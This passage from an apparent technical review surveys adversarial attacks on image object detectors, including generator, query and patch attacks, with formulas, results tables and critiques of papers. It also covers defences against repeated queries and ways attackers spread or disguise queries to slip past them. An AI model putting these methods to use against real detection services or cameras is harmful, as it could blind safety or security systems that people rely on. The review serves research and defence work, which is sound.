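GAMA chooses its text from phrases such as "a photo depicts car and bicycle", which it builds from pairs of classes that appear together in the training images. In each round, it draws some phrases at random and picks the one whose embedding is least similar to that of the clean image. For a picture of a sofa and a bottle, that might be the car and bicycle phrase.

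Aich and colleagues attribute GAMA's transfer to the knowledge in CLIP's embeddings. But the surrogate and CLIP learned their features separately, so there is no reason to expect the tenth number in the surrogate's feature vector to mean the same thing as the tenth in CLIP's embedding. The text embedding may partly work as an arbitrary target, like UEA's random feature map. Replacing CLIP's embeddings with random vectors would help settle this.

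The version of CLIP affects how well GAMA works. In one test, apparently with VGG19 as the surrogate, GAMA with the ViT-B/16 version reduced a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to 22.3%. With ViT-B/32, accuracy fell only to 49.6%. CDA, an older generator attack that doesn't use CLIP, reduced it to 47.3%.

### GAMA's results on detectors

Aich and colleagues tested GAMA on four detectors trained on COCO, at a perturbation budget of 10. These are the mAP values at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

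| Surrogate and training images | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | DETR | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58.2 | 55.4 | 60.7 | 63.3 |
| VGG19, VOC | 23.4 | 20.7 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| ResNet-152, VOC | 17.2 | 13.8 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| VGG19, COCO | 24.6 | 21.4 | 13.4 | 15.5 |
| ResNet-152, COCO | 15.4 | 12.8 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| DenseNet-169, COCO | 7.8 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

The attack transfers to detectors with a different backbone, which UEA's experiments didn't test. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet both use a ResNet-50 backbone here, but a generator trained against VGG19 removes about 60% of their mAP, and one trained against DenseNet-169 removes nearly 90%. Aich and colleagues don't report how random noise affects the detectors, but noise is unlikely to explain losses of more than 30 points at this budget.

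The two transformer detectors lose the most, whereas in EBAD's results DETR was the hardest victim to fool. But EBAD's attack had to produce a chosen false label, while GAMA's only has to make the detections worse. DETR may be easy to disrupt but hard to steer towards a particular mistake.

CLIP's contribution is less consistent than GAMA's overall results. With generators trained on VOC, GAMA reduces the four detectors' average to 17.0 with VGG19 as the surrogate and 12.1 with ResNet-152, compared with 24.4 and 26.4 for the best attacks without CLIP. With generators trained on COCO, an older attack called TAP does better with VGG19, reducing the average to 11.3 compared with GAMA's 18.7. The two best attacks are close with ResNet-152, and GAMA is far ahead only with DenseNet-169.

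TAP pushes apart the surrogate's features for the clean and perturbed images. With VGG19, switching TAP's training images from VOC to COCO reduced the detectors' average from 32.9 to 11.3, while GAMA's result hardly changed. GAMA may therefore be most useful to an attacker who lacks images like the victim's training data. COCO is also larger than VOC, so TAP may have improved because it had more training images rather than because they were more like the victim's.

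Adding surrogates didn't help GAMA. When Aich and colleagues trained one generator against all three surrogate classifiers, multi-label classifiers on VOC still averaged 43.6%, compared with 32.7% when the generator was trained against VGG19 alone. They suggest that the three surrogates' features don't complement each other. A larger ensemble did help EBAD, but EBAD also used queries to adjust the surrogates' weights.

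### LPD-Attack: mixing up parts of a scene

GAMA compares features for the image as a whole. Aich, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks*, compare them location by location. In a picture of a cyclist, the features at the person's head differ from those at the bicycle's wheel. Their method, LPD-Attack, trains a generator to make the features at the head less like the original head and more like other parts of the scene. (A "patch" here is a location in a feature map, not a printed pattern.)

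For each location, the loss is:

L_patch = −log( e^s / ( e^s + Σ e^r ) )

Here s is the similarity between the perturbed features and the clean features at the same location. Each r is the similarity between those perturbed features and the clean features at another location. Suppose there are only four other locations, s is 2, and every r is 0. The fraction is 7.39 / 11.39 = 0.65, and the loss is 0.43. If the attack reduces s to 0 and raises one r to 2, the fraction falls to 0.09 and the loss rises to 2.43. LPD-Attack maximises this loss together with the overall difference between the clean and perturbed features. It compares each location with 128 others, and it uses four layers of the surrogate so that the attacker doesn't have to search for the best one.

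The surrogates are again ResNet-152, DenseNet-169 and VGG19, and the budget is 10. Unlike GAMA, LPD-Attack has no reported results on detectors. Aich and colleagues tested it only on classifiers, including single-label classifiers trained on datasets the generator had not seen.

LPD-Attack improves only slightly on older attacks when the victim resembles the surrogate. With generators trained on VOC, it leaves multi-label classifiers on the same dataset with an average accuracy of 54.4%, compared with 55.3% for TDA, the best older attack. On ImageNet classifiers the gap is much larger, at 45.1% and 69.9%. Aich and colleagues say these averages cover three surrogates, but the ImageNet figures exactly match their detailed results for ResNet-152 alone.

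The comparison with TDA is also doubtful. The GAMA paper tested the same attack under the name TAP, also with ResNet-152, VOC and a budget of 10. The attack reduced the same ImageNet classifiers to 43.6% accuracy, which would make TDA slightly stronger than LPD-Attack. The two papers trained their generators somewhat differently, and the result evidently depends heavily on such details.

### Does a generator transfer better than PGD?

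Many papers on generators argue that these attacks transfer better because the generator learns from many images rather than one. *AIM* (2025) says that iterative attacks often take longer and may transfer less well, but also that a generator can overfit to its surrogate or training images.

*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares two older generators with several iterative attacks on classifiers, all using the same vision transformer as the surrogate. The CDA generator fooled a ResNet-50 classifier on 74.3% of images and the BIA generator on 21.8%, while a standard iterative attack reached 32.3%. A generator can therefore transfer much better than an iterative attack or somewhat worse, depending on how the attacker trains it. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*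 also found that the success of generators varies with their training loss.

BIA's poor result also shows that attacking features doesn't guarantee transfer. It uses a feature loss, whereas CDA uses the surrogate's final outputs.

dSVA, the new attack in the same paper, combines features from two transformers that learned from images without labels. One mainly captures overall shapes and the other local textures. Training against both fooled ResNet-50 on 81.7% of images, compared with 57.6% and 78.1% for each alone, and combining them helped against all twelve classifiers tested. This fits the explanation for GAMA's disappointing ensemble, since combining surrogates should help most when they have learned different features. It is an open question whether dSVA's advantage carries over to detectors.

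### The cost before the first image

A generator takes seconds or less to run but hours to train. These are the requirements of the three attacks:

| | UEA | GAMA | LPD-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Faster R-CNN | Multi-label classifier and CLIP | Multi-label classifier |
| Training images | VOC 2007 | VOC or COCO | VOC or COCO |
| Training time | Six passes, hours not reported | About 1 hour (VOC) or 10 hours (COCO) | 1 hour (VOC) or 10 hours (COCO) |
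| Graphics cards | Not reported | 1 | 2 |
| Perturbation budget | None stated | 10 | 10 |
| Unseen detectors tested | SSD300 | Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, DETR, Deformable DETR | None |

At 1.68 seconds per image, TOG could process about 2,100 images in the hour it takes to train GAMA on VOC. That is about 71 seconds of video at 30 frames per second, so an attacker with a longer video would save time with GAMA's generator. Someone who wants to perturb a few photographs would be better off with PGD.

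The training time also excludes failed attempts. According to the GAMA paper, an attacker using TAP has to train a separate generator for each of about five layers in each surrogate to find the best layer. GAMA avoids this search by using a layer whose output has the same length as CLIP's embeddings.

After training, there are no queries to pay for or hide, but the attacker also can't adjust an attack that fails.

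### Little control over the false label

The three generators take only an image as input, so an attacker can't specify which object to change or what to change it into. UEA draws its false classes at random during training, and GAMA picks the phrase that fits the image worst.

Aich and colleagues trained a targeted version of LPD-Attack to make a classifier report "person" for every image. Even with the victim's own weights and a larger budget of 16, it scored only 35.0%, compared with 34.6% and 34.9% for two older generators. This may be partly because the targeted version, as the paper describes it, minimises the patch loss instead of maximising it, which should make each location look more like the original and so work against the new label.

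An attacker could train a separate generator for each false class, which is training that EBAD does not need. At GAMA's training times, this would take 20 hours for VOC's 20 classes and 800 hours, or about 33 days, for COCO's 80.

Newer generators for classifiers take the target as a second input. In *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the attacker supplies one image of the target class, and the generator produces a perturbation meant to make the classifier predict that class. *AIM* also uses a guiding image.

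A perturbation generator can evidently learn to produce patterns that resemble the target class. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021) scaled up perturbations from a generator trained on one classifier and showed them to three other classifiers without the original images. The average confidence in the target class was between 0.35 and 0.46, compared with less than 0.01 for perturbations from an iterative attack.

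A pattern that looks like a dog may be less useful against a detector, because it could make the detector falsely detect dogs all over the image without changing the label of the one object the attacker cares about. To relabel that object, the generator would probably also need the object's position as an input.

### Newer generators and diffusion models

Much of the recent work on generators still attacks classifiers. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) trains a generator on ImageNet with VGG-16 as the surrogate and compares it with GAMA on classifiers. *Cross-Task Attack* (2024) trains generators with perturbation budgets of 10 and 16 and tests them on a classifier, a segmentation network and one detector, SSD. Results on a single detector from 2015 can't show how well the generators transfer to current designs.

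Other researchers use diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in many small steps. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of such attacks, lists one that Wang and others published in 2025 and tested on YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and DETR. The attack leaves a pretrained diffusion model unchanged and perturbs its internal representation of the image at each step. The survey classifies it as grey-box and reports that it lowered mAP by an average of 1.52% more than earlier methods while improving image quality by 1.71%.

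These gains are modest, and an attack that intervenes at every step is presumably much slower than a single forward pass. Most of the other diffusion attacks on detectors in the survey's table produce patches that look like logos or T-shirt designs. The attacker needs to compute a patch only once, so a slow method is acceptable.

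## What can an attacker do with queries alone?

A query attack uses the victim detector's outputs to refine a perturbation, whereas a perturbation generator is fully trained before the attack. The attacker, who may have no detector of their own, submits many slightly different versions of one image and keeps the changes that bring the victim's output closer to the goal. The Evaporate Attack and PRFA use only this method, while other attacks combine it with surrogates.

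Most query attacks need confidence scores, since boxes and labels alone rarely show whether a small change has helped.

### Evaporate: a swarm of candidates

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *An adversarial attack on DNN-based black-box object detectors*, introduced the Evaporate Attack and reported that it works on both one-stage and two-stage detectors. It searches with particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is a complete candidate, in this case a perturbed image, and the swarm moves many of them at once. In its standard form, the method updates each particle's velocity v and position x as follows:

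v ← w · v + a · (p − x) + b · (g − x)

x ← x + v

Here p is the best position this particle has found, g is the best that any particle has found, and w, a and b control how strongly each part counts. The method draws part of a and b at random in every round. Suppose a particle has changed one pixel value by 2 and its velocity is 1. Its own best change was 4, the swarm's best was 8, and w, a and b are all 0.5. The new velocity is 0.5 + 1 + 3 = 4.5, so the change grows to 6.5.

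The attacker needs a single number to decide which position is best. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), which uses a swarm to design patches that hide pedestrians from infrared cameras, scores each position as 1 minus the detector's average confidence. A patch that lowers the average confidence from 0.8 to 0.3 therefore raises the score from 0.2 to 0.7.

Each particle needs at least one query per round, so 30 particles and 100 rounds take at least 3,000 queries. The number of values to search also matters. An infrared patch needs only a small set of numbers to describe its shape and layout, while a whole-image perturbation can have 1.8 million values. *Thermal Topology Collapse* recommends the method for compact searches like the one for a patch.

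### PRFA: flipping rectangles

*Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) makes the search smaller by changing whole rectangles at once. The attack, PRFA, picks a rectangle and flips the sign of the perturbation inside it, so that +10 becomes −10. If the victim's output gets worse, the attacker keeps the flip. A single query can test a change to all 3,600 colour values in a rectangle of 40 by 30 pixels. PRFA also narrows the search in advance to promising parts of the image and attacks several rectangles at the same time.

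PRFA needs boxes and confidence scores, and NMS makes those scores less informative. Suppose the best box on a dog has a score of 0.92 and NMS hides a neighbouring box at 0.85. If a flip lowers the best box's score to 0.80, the detector reports the neighbour instead. The attacker sees a drop of only 0.07, although the flip lowered the original box's score by 0.12.

### GARSDC: a genetic search with a head start

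Some of the same researchers presented GARSDC a year later, in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*. It tries to remove correct boxes and add false ones at the same time, on the theory that the false boxes stop new correct ones from appearing. For each box, it compares the score f of the box's current class c with that of the best other class:

margin = max f_other − f_c

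A positive margin means that a box's label has changed. The attack raises the margin for correct boxes and lowers it for false ones, so that the false boxes keep their wrong labels. To compute the margin, the attacker needs the two highest class scores for each box, but a service that returns one label and one score per box doesn't provide the second.

The search is a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters the best candidates found so far:

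1. The attacker computes one perturbation on Faster R-CNN and another on SSD, with 20 gradient rounds each. These two form the starting population.
2. They pick a random region of the image and divide it into four parts.
3. In each part, they compare the two perturbations. The weaker one usually copies values from the stronger one, and sometimes changes at random.
4. They keep the best result and move on to a new region. The regions shrink as the attack goes on.

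Step 1 requires the weights of two surrogates, so GARSDC is a hybrid of a transfer attack and a query attack. The researchers allowed 4,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of about 13. They tested the attacks on part of COCO's validation set. These are the mAP values, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the average number of queries:

| Victim | No attack | Square Attack | PRFA | GARSDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
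| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.23 (3,505) | 0.20 (3,500) | 0.04 (1,837) |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.21 (3,578) | 0.23 (3,395) | 0.15 (3,106) |
| GFL | 0.59 | 0.33 (3,751) | 0.31 (3,570) | 0.16 (1,838) |
| CenterNet | 0.44 | 0.25 (3,591) | 0.25 (3,697) | 0.12 (2,817) |
| YOLOX | 0.52 | 0.32 (3,502) | 0.31 (3,220) | 0.23 (2,691) |
| DetectoRS | 0.61 | 0.45 (3,957) | 0.41 (3,925) | 0.28 (2,938) |

The Square Attack, which changes random squares of pixels, was developed for classifiers. PRFA was designed for detectors but lowers mAP by only about 0.01 more on average. GARSDC leaves the victims with about 0.12 less than PRFA does and takes about 1,000 fewer queries, a saving of 29%. (The paper's abstract says "about 1000 times", which sounds like a thousandfold reduction.)

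Much of GARSDC's lead comes from the surrogates. On GFL, starting PRFA from a surrogate's perturbation lowered its result from 0.31 to 0.21, two thirds of the way to GARSDC's 0.16. Adding the second surrogate cut GARSDC's average query count from 3,037 to 1,838. On YOLOX, the first surrogate didn't improve PRFA's result, but the second lowered GARSDC's from 0.31 to 0.23.

### Why 10 queries beat 3,500

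Cai and colleagues compare EBAD, their attack with a weighted ensemble, with both methods on ATSS:

| Attack | Surrogates | mAP | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.54 | – |
| PRFA | 0 | 0.20 | 3,500 |
| GARSDC | 2 | 0.04 | 1,837 |
| EBAD | 5 | 0.00 | 10 |

EBAD appears to be 350 times as efficient as PRFA, but its attacker starts with five trained detectors. Before the first query, the attacker runs PGD with their exact gradients to find a perturbation that works on all five. One of them is FCOS, a close relative of ATSS. A PRFA attacker has to learn everything about the victim by querying it.

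The test conditions may also differ. The figures for PRFA and GARSDC match those in the GARSDC paper exactly, so Cai and colleagues seem to have copied them instead of rerunning the attacks. They don't state which images or perturbation budget they used for EBAD in this test. Their other tests on detectors use budgets of 10, 20 and 30, so EBAD's budget here could be somewhat smaller than GARSDC's 13 or more than twice as large. EBAD's search also uses the victim's loss, which reveals more than its confidence scores do.

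Cai and colleagues don't report how well EBAD's first image worked either. If it already brought mAP close to zero, the queries contributed little. The comparison is good evidence that surrogates can replace thousands of queries, but it can't show which search method is best. An attacker who can download detectors similar to the victim has little reason to use PRFA. Queries alone make more sense when no good surrogate exists, as with a detector that has unusual classes or uses an unusual kind of camera.

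### BlackCAtt: finding the important pixels first

BlackCAtt, by Navaratnarajah and colleagues, targets the small set of pixels that is enough to produce a detection. A tool called ReX finds these pixels by covering parts of the image, checking whether the detector still reports the object, and ranking pixels by how much the detection depends on them.

Some of these pixels often lie outside the object's box, as they did for about 62% of YOLOv11's detections. Changing part of the background can therefore make the detector miss an object that was not itself altered. BlackCAtt adds noise to the important pixels inside the box, outside it, or both. Once an attack works, BlackCAtt tries weaker noise and fewer pixels.

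The basic version of Navaratnarajah and colleagues' attack needs only the detector's boxes and labels. Under a fixed limit on visible difference, the best variant removed 33% of YOLOv11's detections, relabeled 22%, and added a false detection in 53% of images. Noise around the edges of the box removed 10%, relabeled 4%, and added a false detection in 23% of images. They also tested Faster R-CNN, which was the easiest to trick into false detections, and RT-DETR, which was the most robust overall.

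A second version also uses confidence scores. The researchers compared it with three existing query attacks on YOLOv11 and gave each up to 3,500 rounds. The first three attacks in this table had a limit on the overall size of the change. The last two could change only 0.5% of the image, but by any amount.

| Attack | Detection removed | Label changed | False detection added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 27.7% | 5.4% | 79.2% |
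| PRFA | 17.7% | 0.2% | 55.6% |
| BlackCAtt, small changes | 22.8% | 1.4% | 68.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 76.9% | 5.6% | 88.2% |
| BlackCAtt, few pixels | 58.2% | 4.6% | 65.3% |

For all five attacks, the easiest goal is to add a false detection, as expected with so many candidate boxes, and the hardest is to change a label, even though any new label counts as a success.

With few pixels, BlackCAtt needs more queries than Sparse-RS once the search for important pixels is included. It removes a detection in an average of 133 queries, compared with 432 for Sparse-RS, but that average leaves out the roughly 2,125 calls to the detector needed to find the pixels. The attacker can reuse the pixels for other goals on the same image, but pursuing all three goals would still take BlackCAtt about 2,500 calls, compared with about 1,470 for Sparse-RS.

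The main advantage of restricting the Square Attack to the important pixels is that the changes are harder to see. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues did this, the attack changed 7% of the image instead of 99%, and its success rate at removing detections fell only from 27.7% to 24.0%.

These tests used images with exactly one detection. In a smaller test on 200 images with several detections, the success rate for removing detections dropped to 5% for the best attacks that made small changes and 16% for the best that changed few pixels. BlackCAtt matched or beat the other attacks in this smaller test. Most street scenes contain more than one object, so the main results probably overstate the danger.

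### PatchBandit: where, what and how large

A patch attack without gradients has to choose the patch's location as well as its pattern. PatchBandit, from *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, uses the victim detector's confidence scores to choose both, and it also adjusts the patch's size.

The attack uses Thompson sampling to choose a location from a grid of cells. It describes each cell by features such as its distance from the object and how much texture it contains, and uses earlier queries to estimate how well cells with those features work. It then draws a random guess from the range of plausible estimates and picks the cell that looks best under that guess. As a result, it mostly returns to promising cells but still tries uncertain ones.

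PatchBandit then adds random noise ε to the patch in several different ways, queries the detector with each version, and combines the results:

θ ← θ + (η / M) · Σ r · ε

Here θ is the patch, η the step size, M the number of versions, and r how much better or worse a version did than the average. Suppose one version raises a pixel value by 1 and lowers the dog's confidence by 0.06, while another lowers the same value by 1 and reduces the confidence by only 0.02. The first gets an r of +1 and the second −1. Multiplying each r by its pixel change gives a positive number in both cases, so the pixel value rises. This gives a rough estimate of the gradient from a few queries instead of one query per pixel value. If progress stalls, PatchBandit enlarges the patch.

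An attack succeeds if the confidence in the top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less. The victims were YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and the transformer detector YOLOS:

| Victim | Success rate | Median patch area | Median queries as listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% of the image | 1,079 or 49 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 177 or 8 |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 8.3% | 290 |

The paper gives two different query counts for each of the first two detectors. The larger count equals 22 times the smaller one plus 1, so the smaller one is probably the number of rounds, with 22 queries in each. The YOLOS figure doesn't fit this pattern if it is a number of queries. If it is also a number of rounds, the attack took about 6,400 queries.

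The paper's main efficiency claim is that PatchBandit needs over three orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier black-box patch, based on 49 "calls" on YOLOv5 against about 110,000 queries. With 1,079 queries, the reduction is about a hundredfold. The earlier patch was also meant to work on many images, whereas PatchBandit optimises a new one for each image.

The listed drops in confidence are also doubtful. The drop listed for Faster R-CNN is 0.075, but nearly 90% of the attacks supposedly lowered confidence by at least 0.25.

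Choosing cells by their features doesn't raise the success rate. A version of the attack that ignored features reached 78.9% on YOLOv5, 89.6% on Faster R-CNN and 61.3% on YOLOS. Using features did halve the queries needed on Faster R-CNN, from 353 to 177. Patch size matters more. A fixed patch covering 14.8% of the image needed only 133 queries on YOLOv5, with a success rate of 71.1%. The paper doesn't report a control test with a plain patch, so some successes may come simply from covering the object.

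The physical test was very small. YOLOv5 labelled a bottle with a printed patch as a chair from the front and as a television when tilted. It still identified two other bottles as bottles but put the bounding boxes in the wrong place.

### Attacks on services in the real world

An image that fools a detector in the laboratory may fail against a real service, which can compress the image, screen it for tampering, or show it to a person. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested query attacks against all three obstacles. They attacked an image classifier standing in for a remote service, so their results apply only indirectly to detectors.

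The goal was to make the classifier label photos of cats as dogs. The researchers compared their attack, ECLIPSE, with the Square Attack and two versions of SimBA, one that changes a single pixel value at a time and one that changes a single frequency pattern. ECLIPSE estimates the gradient from queries and blurs it. It also uses a surrogate to guide where it searches, so it is another hybrid.

| Attack | Lost less than 0.3 confidence after JPEG | ROC-AUC of automatic detection | People saw little or no change |
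|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 89% | 0.50 | 63% |
| SimBA, pixels | 4% | 0.63 | 27% |
| SimBA, frequencies | 5% | 0.73 | 82% |
| Square Attack | 27% | 0.96 | 9% |

The automatic check, which tests for unusual frequencies in the image, detects the Square Attack almost every time but does no better than guessing against ECLIPSE. Like the Square Attack, PRFA changes the image in blocks, so it may be similarly easy to detect, though Panebianco and colleagues didn't test it. The last column comes from a survey of 127 people, who rated images with half the perturbation budget of the other tests.

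The 89% that Panebianco and colleagues call ECLIPSE's success rate after compression may include images that no longer fool the classifier, because ECLIPSE stops as soon as the confidence in "dog" exceeds 0.5 and an image could then lose as much as 0.29. Only 19% of ECLIPSE's images met their stricter threshold, a loss of less than 0.05, compared with 15% for the Square Attack. ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries.

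They name two commercial providers of object detection, api4ai and Clarifai, and say that such services often return the scores of the top few classes. That would be enough for most of the attacks above, but they didn't attack either service. The BASES experiment on Google Cloud Vision relied on surrogates and needed only a few queries per image, so it gives little evidence about whether an attacker without surrogates could submit thousands of queries to such a service unnoticed.

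Price alone probably wouldn't stop them. If a service charged a tenth of a cent per image, PRFA's 3,500 queries would cost $3.50.

### Detecting repeated queries

Query attacks are conspicuous because the attacker submits thousands of nearly identical images. A stateful defence keeps a record of earlier queries to detect this pattern. For example, it can store a short fingerprint of each image, computed so that similar images have similar fingerprints. If one customer submits too many close matches, the service can block the account before the attack succeeds.

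An alarm after 50 close matches would stop a typical PRFA attack, and most PatchBandit attacks on YOLOv5 if 1,079 is the correct median. It wouldn't stop EBAD's 10 queries or the context-aware attack's six. BlackCAtt's preparation might also trigger it, or stand out because few ordinary customers submit the same photo 2,000 times with different parts covered.

Panebianco and colleagues cite a method called OARS that lets query attacks evade stateful defences, and they note that an attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts. A firewall may still notice the sudden rise in traffic. The paper also mentions a defence that adds slight random noise to every image and needs no memory of past queries. If the noise alone moves a confidence score by 0.03, the attacker can't tell from a single query whether a drop of 0.02 came from the last change to the image.

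Stateful defences are harder to use on video. A camera watching a parked car sends thousands of nearly identical frames without any attack, so the defence would need another way to tell an attacker from an ordinary customer.

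## Do the results hold for newer and defended detectors?

Researchers tested most of these attacks on detectors released before 2022, such as Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLOv3. Transformer detectors have since become common. Vision-language pretraining, which uses images paired with text, lets open-vocabulary detectors such as GLIP and Grounding DINO look for anything a user describes in words. Some developers also train their detectors to resist attacks.

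White-box attacks still work on most newer detectors. Attacks prepared on older surrogates do much less damage to them.

### Five attacks under the same rules

Nguyen and colleagues ran five open-source attacks on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, using the 5,000 validation images of COCO 2017. Each attack had at most ten queries or gradient rounds, and the whole-image attacks had a perturbation budget of 10. These are the shares of mAP that the detectors lost:

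| Attack | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| TOG, untargeted | 55.6% | 60.2% |
| TOG, vanishing | 30.8% | 39.2% |
| EBAD, with the victim as the only surrogate | 22.4% | 22.0% |
| EBAD, with both detectors as surrogates | 22.6% | 19.7% |
| Context-aware attack, with both as surrogates | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| DPAttack (a patch) | 20.0% | 14.8% or 22.7% |
| DPatch | 6.4% | 4.0% |

(The paper gives conflicting figures for DPAttack on YOLOv3.)

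Every attack used the victim's own gradients, alone or as part of an ensemble, so none of these tests is really black-box. Measuring attacks by the drop in mAP also favours TOG's untargeted attack over EBAD and the context-aware attack, which only try to relabel one object.

TOG did much worse in the survey than in its original tests. Chow and colleagues' vanishing attack cut YOLOv3's mAP on COCO to 0.51 with a budget of 8 and ten rounds, while in the survey it left the mAP at 32.1 with a larger budget. Nguyen and colleagues had to rewrite TOG for different software, and they acknowledge that their results may differ from the originals. The gap is so large that their version is probably much weaker. DPatch was also at a disadvantage, since its developers used up to 200,000 rounds.

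### How well EBAD transfers to newer detectors

Nguyen and colleagues also ran EBAD with a single surrogate on every pairing of seven detectors, using 500 images. The last column comes from a separate test with random noise on all 5,000 images. All figures are percentages of mAP lost:

| Victim | Surrogate is the victim | Average over six other surrogates | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.4 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
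| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 22.8 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 43.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| RetinaNet | 27.4 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| FCOS | 18.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| DETR | 8.0 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| GLIP | 14.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

On every victim detector, noise alone does more than half as much damage as the average transferred attack. A single surrogate therefore helps EBAD very little, at least as measured by mAP.

Nguyen and colleagues are probably wrong about DETR when they conclude that stronger detectors, such as DETR and GLIP, tend to be relatively robust even to white-box attacks. Attacks designed to lower DETR's accuracy reduce it almost to zero. EBAD did no more damage with DETR's own gradients than with those of the other detectors, which suggests that it makes poor use of them.

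The survey's comparison of smaller and larger surrogate ensembles also included newer detectors. RTMDet is a fast one-stage detector from 2022. The names in the first column include the backbone where there are several versions, and the figures are again percentages of mAP lost:

| Detector | Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates | Those two plus FCOS and SSD | YOLOv3 and GLIP as surrogates | Random noise |
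|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 15.1 | 23.3 | 12.2 | 5.3 |
| RTMDet-L | 7.4 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 4.3 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 5.8 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The newer detectors had the smallest losses. With four surrogates, six of the eleven newer models lost more than 10%, and the largest loss was 13.6%. The survey's claim that they all lost less than 10% is true only with the first pair of surrogates.

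Newer detectors also lose less accuracy to random noise, so part of their advantage is that they tolerate poor images better in general. With four surrogates, the attack reduced the older Faster R-CNN's accuracy 4.4 times as much as noise did, compared with about three times for Grounding DINO. The detectors therefore differ less in their resistance to the adversarial pattern itself than the raw losses suggest.

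Small objects were easier to attack. With four surrogates, Grounding DINO with the Swin-T backbone lost 16.9% of its mAP on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 8.0% on objects larger than 96 by 96. The survey doesn't report the noise results by object size, so small objects may be more sensitive to any change, not just adversarial ones.

### Direct attacks on DETR

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) attacked four versions of DETR using the models' own gradients. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), PGD, and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), which has no fixed perturbation budget and minimises both the size of the perturbation and the true class's lead over the other classes.

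They also designed their own attack. DETR's decoder refines its predictions in several layers, and the new attack adds the box losses from all of them to the C&W loss. These are the mAP values on COCO, averaged over IoU thresholds. "DC5" marks versions with a finer feature map:

| Detector | No attack | FGSM, budget of about 8 | PGD, budget 10 | C&W, strongest setting | Nazeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
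| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 32.7 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| DETR, ResNet-50, DC5 | 43.3 | 34.1 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 33.6 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| DETR, ResNet-101, DC5 | 44.9 | 35.4 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 3.4 |

Ten rounds of ordinary PGD remove more than 80% of DETR's mAP. The new attack beats PGD only on the DC5 versions of DETR, and on the driving dataset KITTI it does worse than PGD on all four versions. The new attack's perturbations are less visible than PGD's, though.

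Nazeri and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the points the victim loses by the points the surrogate loses. PGD perturbations transferred almost fully between the DETR versions, at rates of 94% to 109%. They call transfer to a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 limited, with rates of 43.5% to 71.4% on COCO.

They also conclude that FGSM transfers best to Faster R-CNN. This follows from dividing by the surrogate's loss, which is small for FGSM. Converting the rates for attacks computed on DETR with ResNet-50 back into points gives a different order:

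| Attack | Points DETR loses | Transfer rate | Points Faster R-CNN loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget of about 13 | 12.7 | 66.9% | 8.5 |
| PGD, smaller step size | 32.5 | 54.8% | 17.8 |
| C&W, middle setting | 31.5 | 66.7% | 21.0 |

FGSM lowers mAP the least of the three attacks. If this Faster R-CNN started near 40 points, like the one in Carion and colleagues' comparison, PGD and C&W each cut its mAP roughly in half. That is a large drop for a transfer attack. The detectors' shared use of ResNet backbones may help explain it.

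*Corrupting Attention* tests a white-box attack on DINO, a 2022 successor to DETR and the basis for Grounding DINO. At a budget of 8, the attack reduced the mAP of six DINO versions from 49.2–62.1 to 4.0–11.6. Size and accuracy therefore gave little protection, although the most resistant version had over a billion parameters.

The attack also transferred well between DETR and DINO when both had a ResNet-50 backbone. Perturbations from DETR reduced DINO from 49.2 to 12.2, and those from DINO reduced DETR from 42.1 to 12.4. Older surrogate-based attacks did far less to DINO with a Swin-L backbone, even at twice the budget. DAG and the UEA generator each reduced it from 56.8 to 50.7, and RAD reduced it to 47.2. An attacker targeting a transformer detector should therefore probably compute the perturbation on a similar transformer rather than on Faster R-CNN or YOLOv3.

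### Patches against open-vocabulary and vision-language models

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, trained a patch against each of eleven recent models. Six are detectors, and five are vision-language models with at most about 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a robot or camera. A vision-language model receives an image and a request such as "detect all people" and writes the coordinates of a box as text, so it isn't a detector in the usual sense.

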